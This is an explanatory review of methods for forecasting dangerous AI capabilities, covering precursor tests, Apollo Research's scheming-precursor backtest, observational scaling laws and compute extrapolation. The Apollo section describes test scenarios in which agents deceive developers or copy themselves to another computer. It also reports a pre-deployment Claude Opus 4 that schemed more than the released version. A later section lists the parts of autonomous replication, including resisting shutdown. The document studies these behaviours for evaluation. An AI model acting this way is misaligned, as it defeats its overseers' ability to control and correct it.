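OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses cheap automated tests, called "scalable evaluations", to measure proxies for a dangerous capability. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. For biological weapons, some of these tests check whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages, from the idea to the weapon's release. If a model stays below the thresholds, an internal advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.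 If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a more expensive "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study.

A false alarm in this system leads to an extra investigation, while a miss can end the inquiry. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. It also wants the tests to have high recall, the share of dangerous models that trigger a warning, and high precision, the share of warnings that are correct. In the invented table, recall is 67% and precision is 50%. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical cyber threshold.

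Astra is a case in which an early warning was right. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after preliminary evaluations in August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Before making a final judgement, the company paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. However, the preliminary evaluations already covered cyber ability itself, so the episode is weak evidence on whether a test of one ability can give warning of another.

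According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its models now pass most of the biology precursor tests that the company can run quickly. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

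Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale. But in October 2024 the company acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't make confident predictions of this kind with its techniques. It had used empirical observations and rough predictions instead (Anthropic, 2026, log of policy changes).

### Apollo Research's backtest

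Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines how well a set of precursor tests predicted results on later tests of scheming, which here means deceiving or working against developers or users to reach a conflicting goal. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for scheming, built the precursor tests in May 2024 to measure two abilities it considered important for scheming, and used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. In December 2024 it released tests of scheming itself, so it could later compare results on the two sets.

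One group of precursor tests covers self-reasoning, where an agent must reason about itself to finish a task. In one example from Phuong and colleagues, the agent must write an email containing a particular word, but a filter changes that word in everything the agent writes. The agent must notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. The other group covers theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. In one of these tasks, the agent orders supplies for a party at which the parents will learn their baby's sex. It must read the doctor's email to order the right items, then delete two emails and avoid mentioning the sex to the user.

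The scheming tests give the agent a goal and let it discover that its developers or users want something else. In one test, the agent can respond by copying itself to another computer.

Each test has an easy, a medium and a hard version. In the easy version of the filter task, the agent is told that a filter exists and where to find the list of forbidden words. In the medium version, it gets a suggestion to try out the phrase and look for clues, and in the hard version it gets no hint. In the easy version of the self-copying task, the agent is told to ask itself whether its goals match its developers', and gets a suggestion to copy itself if they don't. The medium version has the questions but not the suggestion. The hard version has neither, though the agent is still told that nothing matters except its goal.

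Apollo ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models and recorded the success rates. It first checked whether the easy, medium and hard versions were in the right order of difficulty. On the precursor tests, models scored higher on the easy version than on the medium one in 75.9% of cases and lower in 8.3%. On the scheming tests, the figures were 55.3% and 7.9%. Ties were much more common between the medium and hard versions, because many models scored zero on both.

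It then looked for pairs of thresholds that would have worked as a warning, using a grid of 10 precursor thresholds and 10 scheming thresholds at each level of difficulty. For example, a pair of 0.3 and 0.1 would have been useful if no model averaging below 0.3 on the precursors had scored above 0.1 on scheming. Some pairs had few misses, meaning models that fell below the precursor threshold but exceeded the scheming threshold, but often for trivial reasons. One such pair was 0.32 on the precursors and 0.85 on scheming. A scheming threshold that high leaves little chance of a miss, whatever the precursor tests measure.

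Pairs of thresholds are more demanding when the precursor threshold is equal to or higher than the scheming threshold. If the precursor abilities come first, a model's precursor score should be higher than its scheming score, and a precursor threshold of 0.3 should catch every model that scores above 0.3 on scheming. Apollo found misses at many of these pairs. It considered the rates of misses and false alarms unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

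Precursor scores were mostly higher than scheming scores on the easy and medium versions of the tests, as they should be, but not on the hard ones. Apollo also fit a straight line to predict scheming scores from precursor scores. The fit was poor overall, though better for the easy versions than for the medium or hard ones. Apollo concluded that the easy precursor tests were somewhat useful for prediction and that the hard ones were neutral or misleading.

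Apollo chose the thresholds and fitted the lines after seeing the scheming results, which made the test easier than a real forecast. A forecaster in May 2024 would have had to set them without knowing which scheming tests would be the most predictable. The study also compared scores from the same models, so it doesn't show how many months of notice a working threshold would have given.

### Why the hard tests failed

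Apollo's explanation is that the hard precursor tests usually depend on one unexpected insight. In the filter task, the agent has to suspect that something is changing its words after it writes them. That almost never happens in ordinary work, so even very capable models often don't check for it and score zero. A zero could mean that a model can't reason about itself, or only that it didn't think of this possibility, so the test required more than the ability it was supposed to measure.

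"Hard" also means something different in the two sets. The harder versions of the filter task remove information the agent needs, while those of the self-copying task remove encouragement to act against the developers, which may change the model's willingness as well as the task's difficulty. So there is no strong reason to expect scores on the two hard versions to rise together.

Apollo Research acknowledges that its scheming tests mix ability with inclination. A model may be able to deceive its developers but not do it. In Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, the released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed significantly less than a pre-deployment version. If the two versions had similar abilities, as seems likely, no test of ability could have predicted the difference. Some researchers also doubt that the tests measure inclination properly. Harry Mayne, a doctoral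 researcher at Oxford quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, argues that scheming requires intent, so a model must do it of its own accord, not because a prompt pushed it.

Inclination can explain the poor fit and the false alarms, because an unwilling model scores below its ability. It can't easily explain the misses, because a model can't scheme successfully without the ability to do so, however willing it is. When a model with a low precursor score succeeds, either the precursor test failed to detect the skill it measures, or the scheming test didn't require that skill. The second is quite possible for the easy scheming tests, whose prompts supply much of the reasoning.

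Apollo describes the work as a research note that is less rigorous than a published paper, warns against broad conclusions, and says both sets of tests could be much better. There are so few tests that one badly designed group could account for much of the result. The backtest is good evidence against these precursor tests but weaker evidence against precursor tests in general.

### Short tests that track SWE-bench

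Brown, Du Toit and colleagues reported more encouraging results for a different kind of target in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025). They suggested that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before the ability to work alone on long tasks. They built simple tests of these qualities, which software can generate, and compared agents' scores with their results on SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems.

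A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes an agent only about 10 steps was strongly correlated with many others that take hundreds. Brown and colleagues used the short tests to predict agents' SWE-bench scores, and the predictions were correct but had large error bars.

Correct predictions with such wide intervals are weak evidence. The correlation of 0.95 could also overstate how well the test predicts. With ten models, for example, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99. Researchers who try several tests and report the best one will tend to overstate how well that test would do on new models.

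These results probably differ from Apollo's in large part because the targets differ. SWE-bench measures whether an agent can repair software when asked, so the agent's inclination plays little part. Brown and colleagues also asked an easier question, because two tests can be highly correlated even if a low score on one doesn't rule out success on the other.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026) shows that the ranking can fail for models that are close together. It compares base models' scores on tests that take little compute with their SWE-bench Verified scores after they have been trained as coding agents. The main comparison covers ten models. One test gave Kimi 21.67% and Qwen 3.5 35B 25.00%, although Kimi ended up 2.1 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified. Another test gave Nemotron Ultra 83.67% and Kimi K2 68.37%, although Nemotron Ultra ended up behind. When the tests disagree like this, the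 paper recommends investigating the model directly. Such cases matter for a warning threshold because the difficult decisions concern models just above or below it.

### Separating a precursor from general capability

Two tests can be highly correlated even if neither ability is needed for the other. Larger and better-trained models tend to improve at many things together, so a test of chess puzzles might also correlate with SWE-bench. Song and colleagues rely on a version of this when they predict agent scores from simpler benchmarks, arguing that both draw on abilities such as planning and writing code. Shared abilities are enough to predict scores from simpler tests, but not to conclude that a model with a low precursor score is safe.

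Suppose general capability G is the only thing connecting A and B. Under a simple linear model, the correlation between them is then

r(A,B) = r(A,G) × r(B,G)

If A and B each have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other will be 0.81. Three of the correlations that Brown and colleagues found were just above 0.8, so they could have arisen without any specific link.

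Apollo measured the two quantities on the right-hand side, using a general intelligence score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The correlation with general capability was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests, though the second was not statistically significant. Their product is 0.34, so from general capability alone we would expect a weak relationship between precursor and scheming scores, explaining about 11% of the variation. The precursor tests largely measured a model's overall capability, which was a poor guide to scheming.

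To see whether a precursor adds information, evaluators can calculate the correlation that remains between A and B after accounting for G:

r(A,B given G) = [r(A,B) − r(A,G) × r(B,G)] / √[(1 − r(A,G)²) × (1 − r(B,G)²)]

If A and B each have a correlation of 0.9 with G, an r(A,B) of 0.83 leaves a partial correlation of only 0.11 after controlling for G, while an r(A,B) of 0.95 leaves 0.74. The adaptability test is so closely correlated with SWE-bench that it could add a lot of information beyond general capability, but that depends on how strongly each test correlates with G. The calculation also needs a good measure of G. If the measure is noisy, some of the effect of general capability will remain and look like a specific link between the tests.

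Forecasting results for new models is a better check. Evaluators fit one formula that predicts performance on the composite task, B, from general capability and another that also uses the score on the precursor, A. They then apply both to model families left out of the fitting. The precursor is useful if the second formula has clearly smaller errors. To check that A is necessary, they should look for models that are strong in general but weak at A. If some of these models can do B, a low score on A doesn't rule out B. Evaluators could create such cases by training two copies of a model differently, so that only one is good at A.

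If precursor tests turn out to add little, developers could base warnings on general capability directly. OpenAI made a proposal partly along these lines in late 2026. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company suggested shared industry thresholds based on perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) together with other evaluations. A general measure can show that a model is more capable than any before it, but not which dangerous ability has arrived.

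### When evaluators can't test the target

Apollo advises testing the ability of interest directly wherever possible, and trying this before building a precursor test. A direct test removes the assumption that the precursor, A, is necessary, which is the hardest assumption to check. The target can often be tested in a simulation. For example, AISI uses cyber ranges to test attacks on simulated company networks.

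For some targets, the full test would be too dangerous to run. Nobody can responsibly let a novice try to release a biological weapon to see whether a model could help. Testing autonomous replication realistically would also be dangerous, because it would mean releasing an agent that tries to spread and stay running. OpenAI defines autonomous replication by its parts: an agent would have to survive, copy itself, resist being shut down, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists it as a research category rather than one it formally tracks, because the account of how the harm would happen was not yet mature.

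Evaluators could test most of these parts separately in a closed environment. If every part is necessary and the tests are fair, an agent can't succeed at the whole task more often than it succeeds at its weakest part. For example, an agent that acquires resources in only 5% of runs could replicate and sustain itself in at most 5%. But a tested skill may not be necessary. An agent that can't earn money might steal it or persuade someone to donate it, so a test of only one method would give false reassurance. High scores on every part wouldn't show that the agent can do the whole task, because it might still fail to combine them.

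Direct tests may also give no advance notice, because a model that scores zero could be one generation away from success or ten. Evaluators can get some notice from the target task itself by giving partial credit, as AISI does on The Last Ones, or by adding hints, as Apollo does in its easy versions. If a model succeeds only with hints, evaluators get a warning about the target task without having to assume that a separate ability comes first.

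## Predicting complex tasks from a model's general benchmark profile

An observational scaling law summarises a model's results on ordinary benchmarks in a few numbers, then uses a curve fitted across existing models to forecast its performance on the target task. Unlike a precursor test, it doesn't rely on evaluators to judge which abilities the task requires. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed the method so that researchers could study how abilities grow without training their own models at many sizes.

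### From a table of scores to a forecast

The method has four steps.

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Reduce each row to two or three numbers, called principal components.
3. Take the models that have also attempted the target task, and fit an S-shaped curve that gives the target score from the components.
4. Calculate the components of a new model from its benchmark scores, and read its forecast off the curve.

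A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. If b₁ to b_T are a model's scores on T benchmarks, and m₁ to m_T are the average scores of all the models, then

PC = w₁(b₁ − m₁) + w₂(b₂ − m₂) + … + w_T(b_T − m_T)

The squares of the weights must add to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give larger differences between models. Within that limit, the first component uses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. The second does the same in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. When scores on all the benchmarks tend to rise together, the first component usually resembles an overall average. Later components then describe a model's mix of skills, such as whether it is better at code than its average would suggest.

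An invented example has three benchmarks and two components. The first component has weights of 2/3 for knowledge, 2/3 for maths and 1/3 for code. The second has weights of −2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so it is high for models that are better at maths and code than at knowledge. Suppose the fitted curve is

forecast = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = −2 + 4 × PC1 + 5 × PC2

| | Knowledge | Maths | Code | PC1 | PC2 | Forecast |
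|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 50% | 40% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 62% |
| Model B | 95% | 60% | 50% | 0.5 | −0.1 | 38% |

Model A is 0.3 above average on every benchmark, so its PC1 is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 and its PC2 is −0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. This gives x = 0.5 and a forecast of 62%. Model B has the same PC1, but its strength is in knowledge, which counts for less on this task.

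To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, someone must also predict its components. Ruan and colleagues assume that within a family, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, each component follows a straight line in the logarithm of training compute C:

PC = ν + θ × log₁₀(C)

Model families have different values of ν and θ because some get more capability from the same compute. If PC1 rises by 0.2 with every tenfold increase in compute and PC2 stays the same, a successor to Model A with ten times the compute would have a PC1 of 0.7 and a forecast of 79%.

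### How the forecasts did

Ruan and colleagues collected results for 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks tested exam knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, school maths and programming, and one was multilingual. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three for about 97%. Within most families, the first component was close to linear in log compute (R² above 0.9).

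Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and tested the curves on the other 30. Four of the targets were tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter and removing the school maths benchmark from the profile. With the original limit, too many of the models used for fitting had already nearly mastered the arithmetic.

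The components predicted the stronger models' scores on all four tasks much better than training compute or model size did. Although the models used for fitting often scored only slightly above chance, the curve still showed where scores would start to climb. On another task, transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the forecast roughly predicted the rise in scores but not its exact course. Ruan and colleagues suggest this was because none of their benchmarks covered the skill well.

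They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate. This is better evidence than most work in this area offers, because nobody could adjust the formulas to fit the new models.

However, the method used the newer models' own benchmark scores. It predicted Llama 3.1 405B's performance on word unscrambling from its scores on exams and programming, not from its size or training compute. The results therefore don't show that anyone could have predicted the model's scores before Meta trained it.

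There is less evidence on agents. AgentBench and AgentBoard each combine several kinds of agent task into one score, and Ruan and colleagues had results on one or both for 27 models. They held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The forecasts for these models were accurate, even though every model used for fitting scored more than 10 points lower. When they held out the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

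The evidence on whether general benchmarks predict agent performance consisted of a few successes and one partial miss. The published formulas are also a reason for caution about which skills matter. The table shows how much each benchmark contributes to x, with scores written as fractions from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 2.63 | 3.36 |
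| MMLU (exam questions) | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 0.82 | −0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.32 | −0.55 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | −0.42 | 2.28 |

Programming has the largest weight in both formulas. On AgentBoard, ten more points on HumanEval would raise a forecast of 40% to about 48%. The other weights differ between the formulas. School maths has a large positive weight for AgentBoard and a small negative one for AgentBench, and exam knowledge has a large weight in one formula and none in the other. The benchmarks contain different tasks, but it's hard to believe that being better at maths makes a model a worse agent. When predictors are this closely correlated and there are so few models, quite different sets of weights can fit about equally well. The programming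 result is more credible because it appears in both formulas, though they were fitted to many of the same models.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted the effect of prompting methods on GSM8K, again leaving that benchmark out of the profile. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. With self-consistency, it does this several times, five in their test, and gives the most common answer. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the stronger models' scores with and without these methods. In these curves, the gain from chain-of-thought grows quickly as models improve, while the further gain from self-consistency grows more slowly. The forecasts for plain prompting were slightly inaccurate on the newer models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training compute alone also gave reasonable forecasts, so the profile added less there.

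Anyone who wants to apply the method to a new task needs the target scores of only about a dozen models, if the models are different enough from each other. Ruan and colleagues chose whole families to minimise the expected prediction error,

Tr[ SᵀS (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹ ]

where S holds the components of all the models and S_M those of the chosen ones. Twelve models chosen this way gave nearly the same curves as all 47. Random selections did much worse, even with 16 models.

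### Separate skills and models that don't exist yet

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tried to predict the benchmark profile itself. Their method needs only a model's size s (in parameters), the number of training tokens t, and results from at least one smaller model in the same family. It assumes that a few hidden skills produce all the benchmark scores, and that each skill grows as

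skill = a + b × log(s) + c × log(t) + d × log(s) × log(t)

The starting level a differs between families and accounts for factors such as the quality of the training data. The other three numbers are the same for every family, so one small model is enough to estimate a for a new family. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of the skills, passed through an S-shaped curve whose lowest value is the score expected from guessing.

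Sharing skills across benchmarks greatly reduces the number of parameters to fit. With 12 benchmarks, 20 model families and three skills, the basic form of Sloth has 129 fitted parameters, compared with 276 for a method that fits each benchmark separately with a starting level for every family.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth by giving it only the smallest model of a family and having it predict the larger models' scores. On average, its errors were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives. Accuracy depends heavily on knowing the family's starting level. For the Yi-1.5 family, Sloth with three skills missed by an average of 1.7 points across the older set of benchmarks. A compute-based curve with a separate starting level for each family missed by 2.3 points, and a compute-based curve that treated all families alike missed by 11.0. A forecaster who knows only a new model's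 compute should therefore expect much larger errors than one who has tested a smaller model from the same family.

The three skills that predicted best looked like reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, whereas knowledge depended strongly on both size and training data. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to do what users ask, greatly improved instruction following in every model family the researchers examined but had mixed effects on the other two skills. A single general score would hide these differences. However, the names are the researchers' interpretations, and the skills change with the number of skills the method uses. Instruction following blends into the other skills if the method uses two, and it no longer appears as a clear skill with four.

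To forecast performance on a more complex task, Maia Polo and colleagues first predicted the skills of Llama 3 70B without using its results, then put these skills into a curve fitted to other models' scores on the task. The forecasts were fairly accurate for writing programs and for a test of emotional intelligence. They tested agent forecasts on only one model, Llama 2 70B Chat, using AgentBench, and had to drop the separate starting levels to avoid overfitting.

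The Sloth paper also compared Sloth with principal components when both could use Llama 3 70B's actual benchmark scores, and their errors on the two target tasks were similar. Sloth's main advantage is therefore that it can forecast a model's performance before the model is trained. There is little sign that Sloth's skills describe what a complex task requires better than principal components do.

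### Whether the components measure capabilities

Kearns (2025) asks whether these numbers measure capabilities at all in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, scores on two maths tests should agree with each other, and more closely than scores on a maths test and a history test do.

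Kearns argues that principal components may fit the quirks of the benchmarks used, because the method counts all differences in scores as differences in capability, including those caused by odd wording or wrong answer keys. Kearns also argues that the first component may mostly reflect model size. Among 4,395 open models tested on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, this component accounted for at least 73% of the variance in scores. In a typical case, model size explained about 53% of the variation in the component.

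The proposed alternative, the structured capabilities model, estimates five hidden capabilities. Each capability depends partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and each subtask has its own error term. Kearns fits the model to scores transformed so that an S-shaped relationship becomes a straight line.

To compare the methods, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a formula to the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted subtask and used it to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error on the transformed scores was 1.16 for the new method, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone.

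Both methods clearly predict better than model size does, but the evidence that the new model beats the principal components is weak. The new model had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and Kearns reports that the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Even a more sensitive test, which compares the two methods subtask by subtask, gives a p-value of about 0.18. About 70% of the difference in average error comes from one subtask, which involves working out when someone could have done something. Without that subtask, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. The new model also used parameter counts and transformed scores, which the principal components didn't, so any real advantage might not come from its error terms.

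It also goes too far to call the first component a stand-in for size, because size explains only about half of the component's variation. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the subtask scores, the average correlation between them fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So some models are better than others of the same size at most subtasks, probably because of better data or training. Kearns also found that a standard factor model had one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance, while the structured model had two large ones, which explained 41% and 36%. But a version with transformed scores and no information about size gave almost the same split, so the change seems to come from allowing for the S-shaped curve rather than from separating size from capability.

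### Why a weighted sum can predict without explaining

The first component is more accurately described as a measure of general capability, whatever its causes. This could explain much of the method's success. If all skills improve together, almost any formula whose output rises with them will predict performance on a complex task well, even if it combines the skills incorrectly.

Suppose a task needs three independent skills, and a model's success rate on the task is the product of its scores on those skills. A forecaster who doesn't know this cubes the model's average score instead. If every model so far has scored equally on all three skills, this formula has always been exactly right. For example, models that score 50%, 70% and 90% on every skill succeed at the task 12.5%, 34% and 73% of the time. A new model scores 95%, 95% and 20% on the three skills. Its average is 70%, so the forecast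 is again 34%, but its true success rate is 18%.

Observational scaling laws have the same weakness. They require no minimum level of each skill, so strength on one benchmark can always make up for weakness on another if both have positive weights. They also have no interaction term, so they can't represent a model that does each part well alone but badly in combination. The curve can include the average loss from combining skills in past models, which is often all a forecaster needs, but it can't predict when a new model will lose more or less than usual.

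Ruan and colleagues' forecasts were most reliable when they used three components, so the mix of skills added useful information beyond general capability. They chose three partly because it performed best across their experiments, so the advantage looks slightly larger than it would in a true forecast. A better test of how skills combine would use models with similar overall averages and very different strengths. Apollo's scheming tests showed that general capability doesn't predict every target.

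### Models and tasks that break the pattern

Neither training compute nor a single general score is a good description of a model with an unusual mix of skills. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, trained largely on synthetic text, scored 44% on MMLU, the same as Llama 2 7B, with about one seventieth of the training compute. It scored 34% on HumanEval, compared with 13% for Llama 2 7B, but was near chance on the multilingual test, where Llama 2 7B scored 75%. Unlike compute, the component method adequately predicted the Phi models' scores on BIG-Bench Hard, because its profile included programming.

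Gemini 3.1 Pro fell well short of its forecast in the banking study by Guo and colleagues. A forecaster can check for unusual models by trying to reconstruct a new model's benchmark scores from its two or three components. If the reconstruction is poor, the model lies outside the pattern that the curve relies on. Even if it is good, the model may still be unusual in a way that no benchmark in the profile measures.

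New training methods can change the relationship between general benchmark scores and performance on agent tasks. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes a 30-billion-parameter model given additional pretraining designed for agents. The model scored 48.9% on research tasks, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 (43.0%) and Kimi K2 (29.6%). This is only indirect evidence, because the comparison is with larger models rather than models with similar general scores. But if such training improves agent skills more than exam scores, a curve fitted to earlier models will underestimate how well the new models do on agent tasks. Fine-tuning a model on the target task could have a similar effect.

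Saturated benchmarks cause a different problem, because a model can't score above 100% however much better it becomes. Ruan and colleagues' formula for AgentBoard forecasts a score of only about 59% for a model with perfect scores on all seven benchmarks. It therefore can't distinguish between later models with nearly perfect scores, or predict that any of them will score much above 59%. The forecaster has to replace the old benchmarks with harder ones and refit the curve. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which supplied most of the data for these studies, stopped taking new models in March 2025. According to Kearns, its creators considered it obsolete because its benchmarks didn't assess newer reasoning and agent abilities.

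Saturation may also help to explain a result that seems to contradict the whole approach. *APTBench* (2025) compares models' scores on five general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, with their scores on agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The correlations were weak, and most were negative. Correlations shrink when the models are close together in ability. If r is the correlation across a wide range of models, and the spread of general scores in a narrower group is u times as large, the correlation in that group is about

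r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.9 across all models falls to 0.38 in a group with a fifth of the spread. If that group is small, chance could easily make the correlation negative. Ruan and colleagues included models ranging from the very weak Dolly to GPT-4, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. For someone choosing between leading models, the relevant correlation is the one within that narrower range.

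General benchmarks may also contain the right information, but mixed with questions that don't matter for agents. Song and colleagues avoided this by selecting individual questions for each agent benchmark. Their small errors on SWE-bench Verified suggest that scores on questions chosen for the target benchmark can predict results that broad averages don't.

No choice of weights helps if the target needs a skill that the profile doesn't measure. In Kearns's results, the advantage of predicting from principal components rather than from model size alone varied greatly between subtasks. For questions about a table of penguins, the components gave 92% less error. The profile included a very similar subtask, about the colours of objects in a list, and scores on the two had a correlation of 0.93. For a puzzle about who is lying, the components gave only 22% less error, and Kearns's own model gave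 32% less. Agents need skills that ordinary question-and-answer tests rarely measure, such as noticing that an action has failed and recovering from it.

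## Extrapolating from smaller models before the ability appears

Observational scaling laws mostly rely on a new model's own benchmark scores. A developer that trains its own models can forecast earlier by training small models with the same methods and data and extrapolating from them.

The usual forecast has two links. The first predicts pretraining loss from training compute C:

loss = c + a × C^(−b)

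The developer fits the positive numbers a, b and c to the small models. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second link converts the loss into a task score, often with an S-shaped curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta used a version of this chain for Llama 3. Meta's version used the loss on the task's correct answers rather than the loss on general text.

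The first link has a long record of success, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such curves are empirical regularities and may break down beyond the range people have tested. The second link is weaker because pretraining loss is an average over a huge amount of text, most of which has little to do with any one task. Two models can have the same loss even if one is better at code and the other at history. Errors in the first link also carry over into the second. If a task score rises by 2 points for every 0.01 nats that loss falls, a loss forecast that misses by 0.02 nats adds 4 points of error to the score forecast, before counting any error in the second curve.

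### GPT-4 and later tests of the same idea

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered these predictions before training finished, using only information from before training. The formula goes directly from compute to the task:

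−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by smaller models' performance. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

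Few forecasts in this field were registered in advance, so this is valuable evidence. But it covers only short, self-contained functions, and it excludes the problems on which small models' results were least informative. The average logarithm of the pass rates also differs from the share of problems solved. If a model has pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems, its average pass rate is 50%, but converting the average logarithm back into a pass rate gives 30%.

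OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find tests on which larger models do worse. Accuracy on this task had fallen as earlier models grew, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4's accuracy rose.

Outsiders can't repeat the GPT-4 forecast because OpenAI didn't publish the model's size or training compute. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar formula on Pythia, a family of public models with up to 12 billion parameters. They backtested it by predicting the largest model's pass rate on 128 school maths problems from sets of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) with less and less training compute. The forecasts were reliable only if the fit included checkpoints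 with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With up to 100 attempts per problem, the error in the negative logarithm of the pass rate then settled at around 10%.

This range is shorter than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast. OpenAI had designed its training methods to scale predictably and had excluded the hardest problems, and either could explain the difference.

Krajewski and colleagues also skip the middle link. They argue that the two-link chain compounds the errors of each stage, and fit accuracy Q directly to compute:

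−ln(Q) = A / C^α

For example, if accuracy is 30% at one level of compute and 50% with ten times as much, the formula predicts 67% with a hundred times as much. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted the formula to their own models and predicted the accuracy of larger ones, trained with up to 6.7 times the compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school maths set GSM8K.

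These results are good, but they extrapolate only a short distance. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy to fit. The method therefore can't predict when an ability will first appear.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where the relationship with compute gets lost on multiple-choice tests. The score comes from a series of calculations:

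1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert the logarithm into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the answers on offer.
4. Count the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability.

The third and fourth steps also depend on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right, but if one of them has all the remaining 0.6, the model gets it wrong. A forecaster who knows only that the correct answer will have a probability of 0.4 can't tell whether the model will get the question right.

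For five model families and 12 benchmarks, the researchers calculated how closely the score on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the logarithm from the first step. After the third step, it was above 0.75 for only about 40%, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The Brier score didn't restore them, because it also depends on the wrong answers.

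Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer more probability than every wrong answer, so the average probability of the wrong answers is a poor guide to whether it will. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong answer to each question. These probabilities tend to rise with compute, as does the probability of the correct answer, but for a given probability of the correct answer they vary by several orders of magnitude.

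This explanation applies to tests with a fixed list of answers. An agent repairing software or scheduling a meeting doesn't choose from such a list, so this difficulty may not affect forecasts for agents, though others do.

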